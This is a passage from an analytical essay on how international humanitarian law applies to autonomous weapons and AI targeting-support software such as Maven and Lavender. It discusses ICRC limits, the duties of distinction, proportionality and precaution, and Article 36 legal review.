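The December draft already required states to restrict the types of target, the duration, the geographical area and the number of engagements a weapon could undertake by itself. The experts' 2023 report included similar limits, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Phalanx already keeps within most of these limits. In effect, the ICRC accepts Phalanx but would require new weapons to meet the conditions that make it acceptable.

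Patriot would probably pass too, because a military aircraft is a military object by nature and the software searches for aircraft, not pilots. But a limit on target types wouldn't have prevented the misidentifications of 2003, and limits on time and place also leave some risks. Enemark notes that Harpy can't fly beyond a set area or time, but apparently has no way to call off its attack if people unexpectedly come near the radar.

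The proposal covers only autonomous weapons, so it wouldn't restrict Maven or Lavender. If governments extended it to software that recommends targets, they would have to forbid software like Lavender from nominating people and stop staff from using Maven to nominate an ordinary house that fighters had occupied. The restriction on houses seems too strict, because an officer can check who is in the house now, while there may be nobody to check once a weapon is in flight.

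### Duties that apply whatever the tool

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, sets out three duties that govern an attack whether or not software helped to plan it. Under the rule of distinction, attackers may aim only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians and to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. The United States and Israel are not parties to the Protocol, but both accept the basic principles as customary law.

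Ship defence is a poor legal precedent for target lists in large part because the duty to verify targets extends only to what is feasible, which depends on the circumstances, including the time and information available. When a missile is six seconds away, a crew can do almost nothing more to verify it, so most of their duty lies in choosing the settings carefully beforehand. Under the same rule, staff who have a day must do much more. A headquarters that chose a hurried pace would also find it harder than a ship under attack to argue that further checks weren't feasible.

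Blanchard and Bruun describe another legal difference between autonomous weapons and decision support. Someone who uses an autonomous weapon assesses distinction and proportionality before activating it, and the danger is that the assessment will no longer hold when the weapon strikes. An officer using decision support sees the software's output while making the assessment, and the question is how far the law allows the officer to rely on that output. Long experience with Aegis provides little guidance on this question because its crews mostly judged tracks that a radar had measured, not the probability that a person belonged to an armed group.

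Software can affect a legal decision that a human formally makes. In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), Anna Greipl notes that the protocol addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which implies human beings. Greipl gives the example of a system that screens for threats by how people walk, which might flag a disabled civilian who moves differently from the people in its training data. An officer still formally decides whether this person is a civilian, but may be less likely to notice the mistake if the flag matches what they already assumed.

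According to Lyngaas, the law holds commanders responsible for their decisions but doesn't explicitly limit where armed forces may use AI in the process of choosing and attacking a target. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser at the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that an inquiry into the Minab strike would examine whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI system involved.

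### The idea that the software is only an aid

Even if these duties apply to all targeting, governments spent a decade negotiating over weapons and much less time on the software that proposes targets. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue that the software went unregulated because people saw it as merely an aid to humans. As long as an officer approved the attack, the software seemed harmless compared with a weapon that could fire by itself.

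Dorsey and Bo's case study is Israel's reported use of Lavender, Gospel and "Where's Daddy?" since October 2023. They argue that such systems help identify, select and nominate targets, and can limit or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. They therefore want regulators to consider more than autonomous weapons.

The UN definition supports their account, since it leaves out software whenever an officer intervenes. The Israeli military also shows the attitude they criticise when it describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. But the neglect may also have arisen because much of this software does intelligence work, which governments keep secret and rarely regulate by treaty. And although no rules have been written specially for the software, an officer who approves an unlawful attack on its advice is still responsible.

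Blanchard and Bruun see three options for governments: adding decision support to the talks on autonomous weapons, starting a separate process for it, or giving it no special treatment. Adding it to the existing talks would make use of a decade of work on human control. But those talks require consensus, and governments would have another subject to disagree about with at least two more years of talks on weapons still ahead.

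### Legal review of targeting software

Article 36 of the same protocol requires states to review any new weapon, means or method of warfare and determine whether the law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article does not bind the United States, but the country has had its own weapons review policy since the 1970s. Autonomous weapons clearly need such a review. Blanchard and Bruun find it less clear whether decision support does, and note that states have not addressed this systematically.

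The ICRC classes software built into a weapon platform as a "means" of warfare and software that influences how forces use their weapons as a "method", so both would need legal review. The second classification is persuasive for Maven, which helps determine what American forces attack. Taken literally, though, it would also cover weather forecasts and road maps. A workable rule could require review of software that nominates or ranks targets or estimates civilian harm, and exempt general-purpose tools.

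Past approvals of Aegis do not help in such a review, because lawyers assess a particular system in its expected use. For Maven, they would need to know how often it misidentifies objects in the places where staff will use it, how old its records are, whether officers can see how old they are, and how long reviewers normally have to check its output. A program might be approved for planned strikes that allow a day of checking but rejected for use at a thousand decisions an hour.

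Software updates further complicate legal review. The December draft would have states review changes that significantly affect how an autonomous weapon identifies and selects targets. If the same rule had applied to targeting software, Maven's overnight retraining for Ukraine might have needed a new review. Lawyers would have to rely on test results, and could save time by approving the tests in advance.
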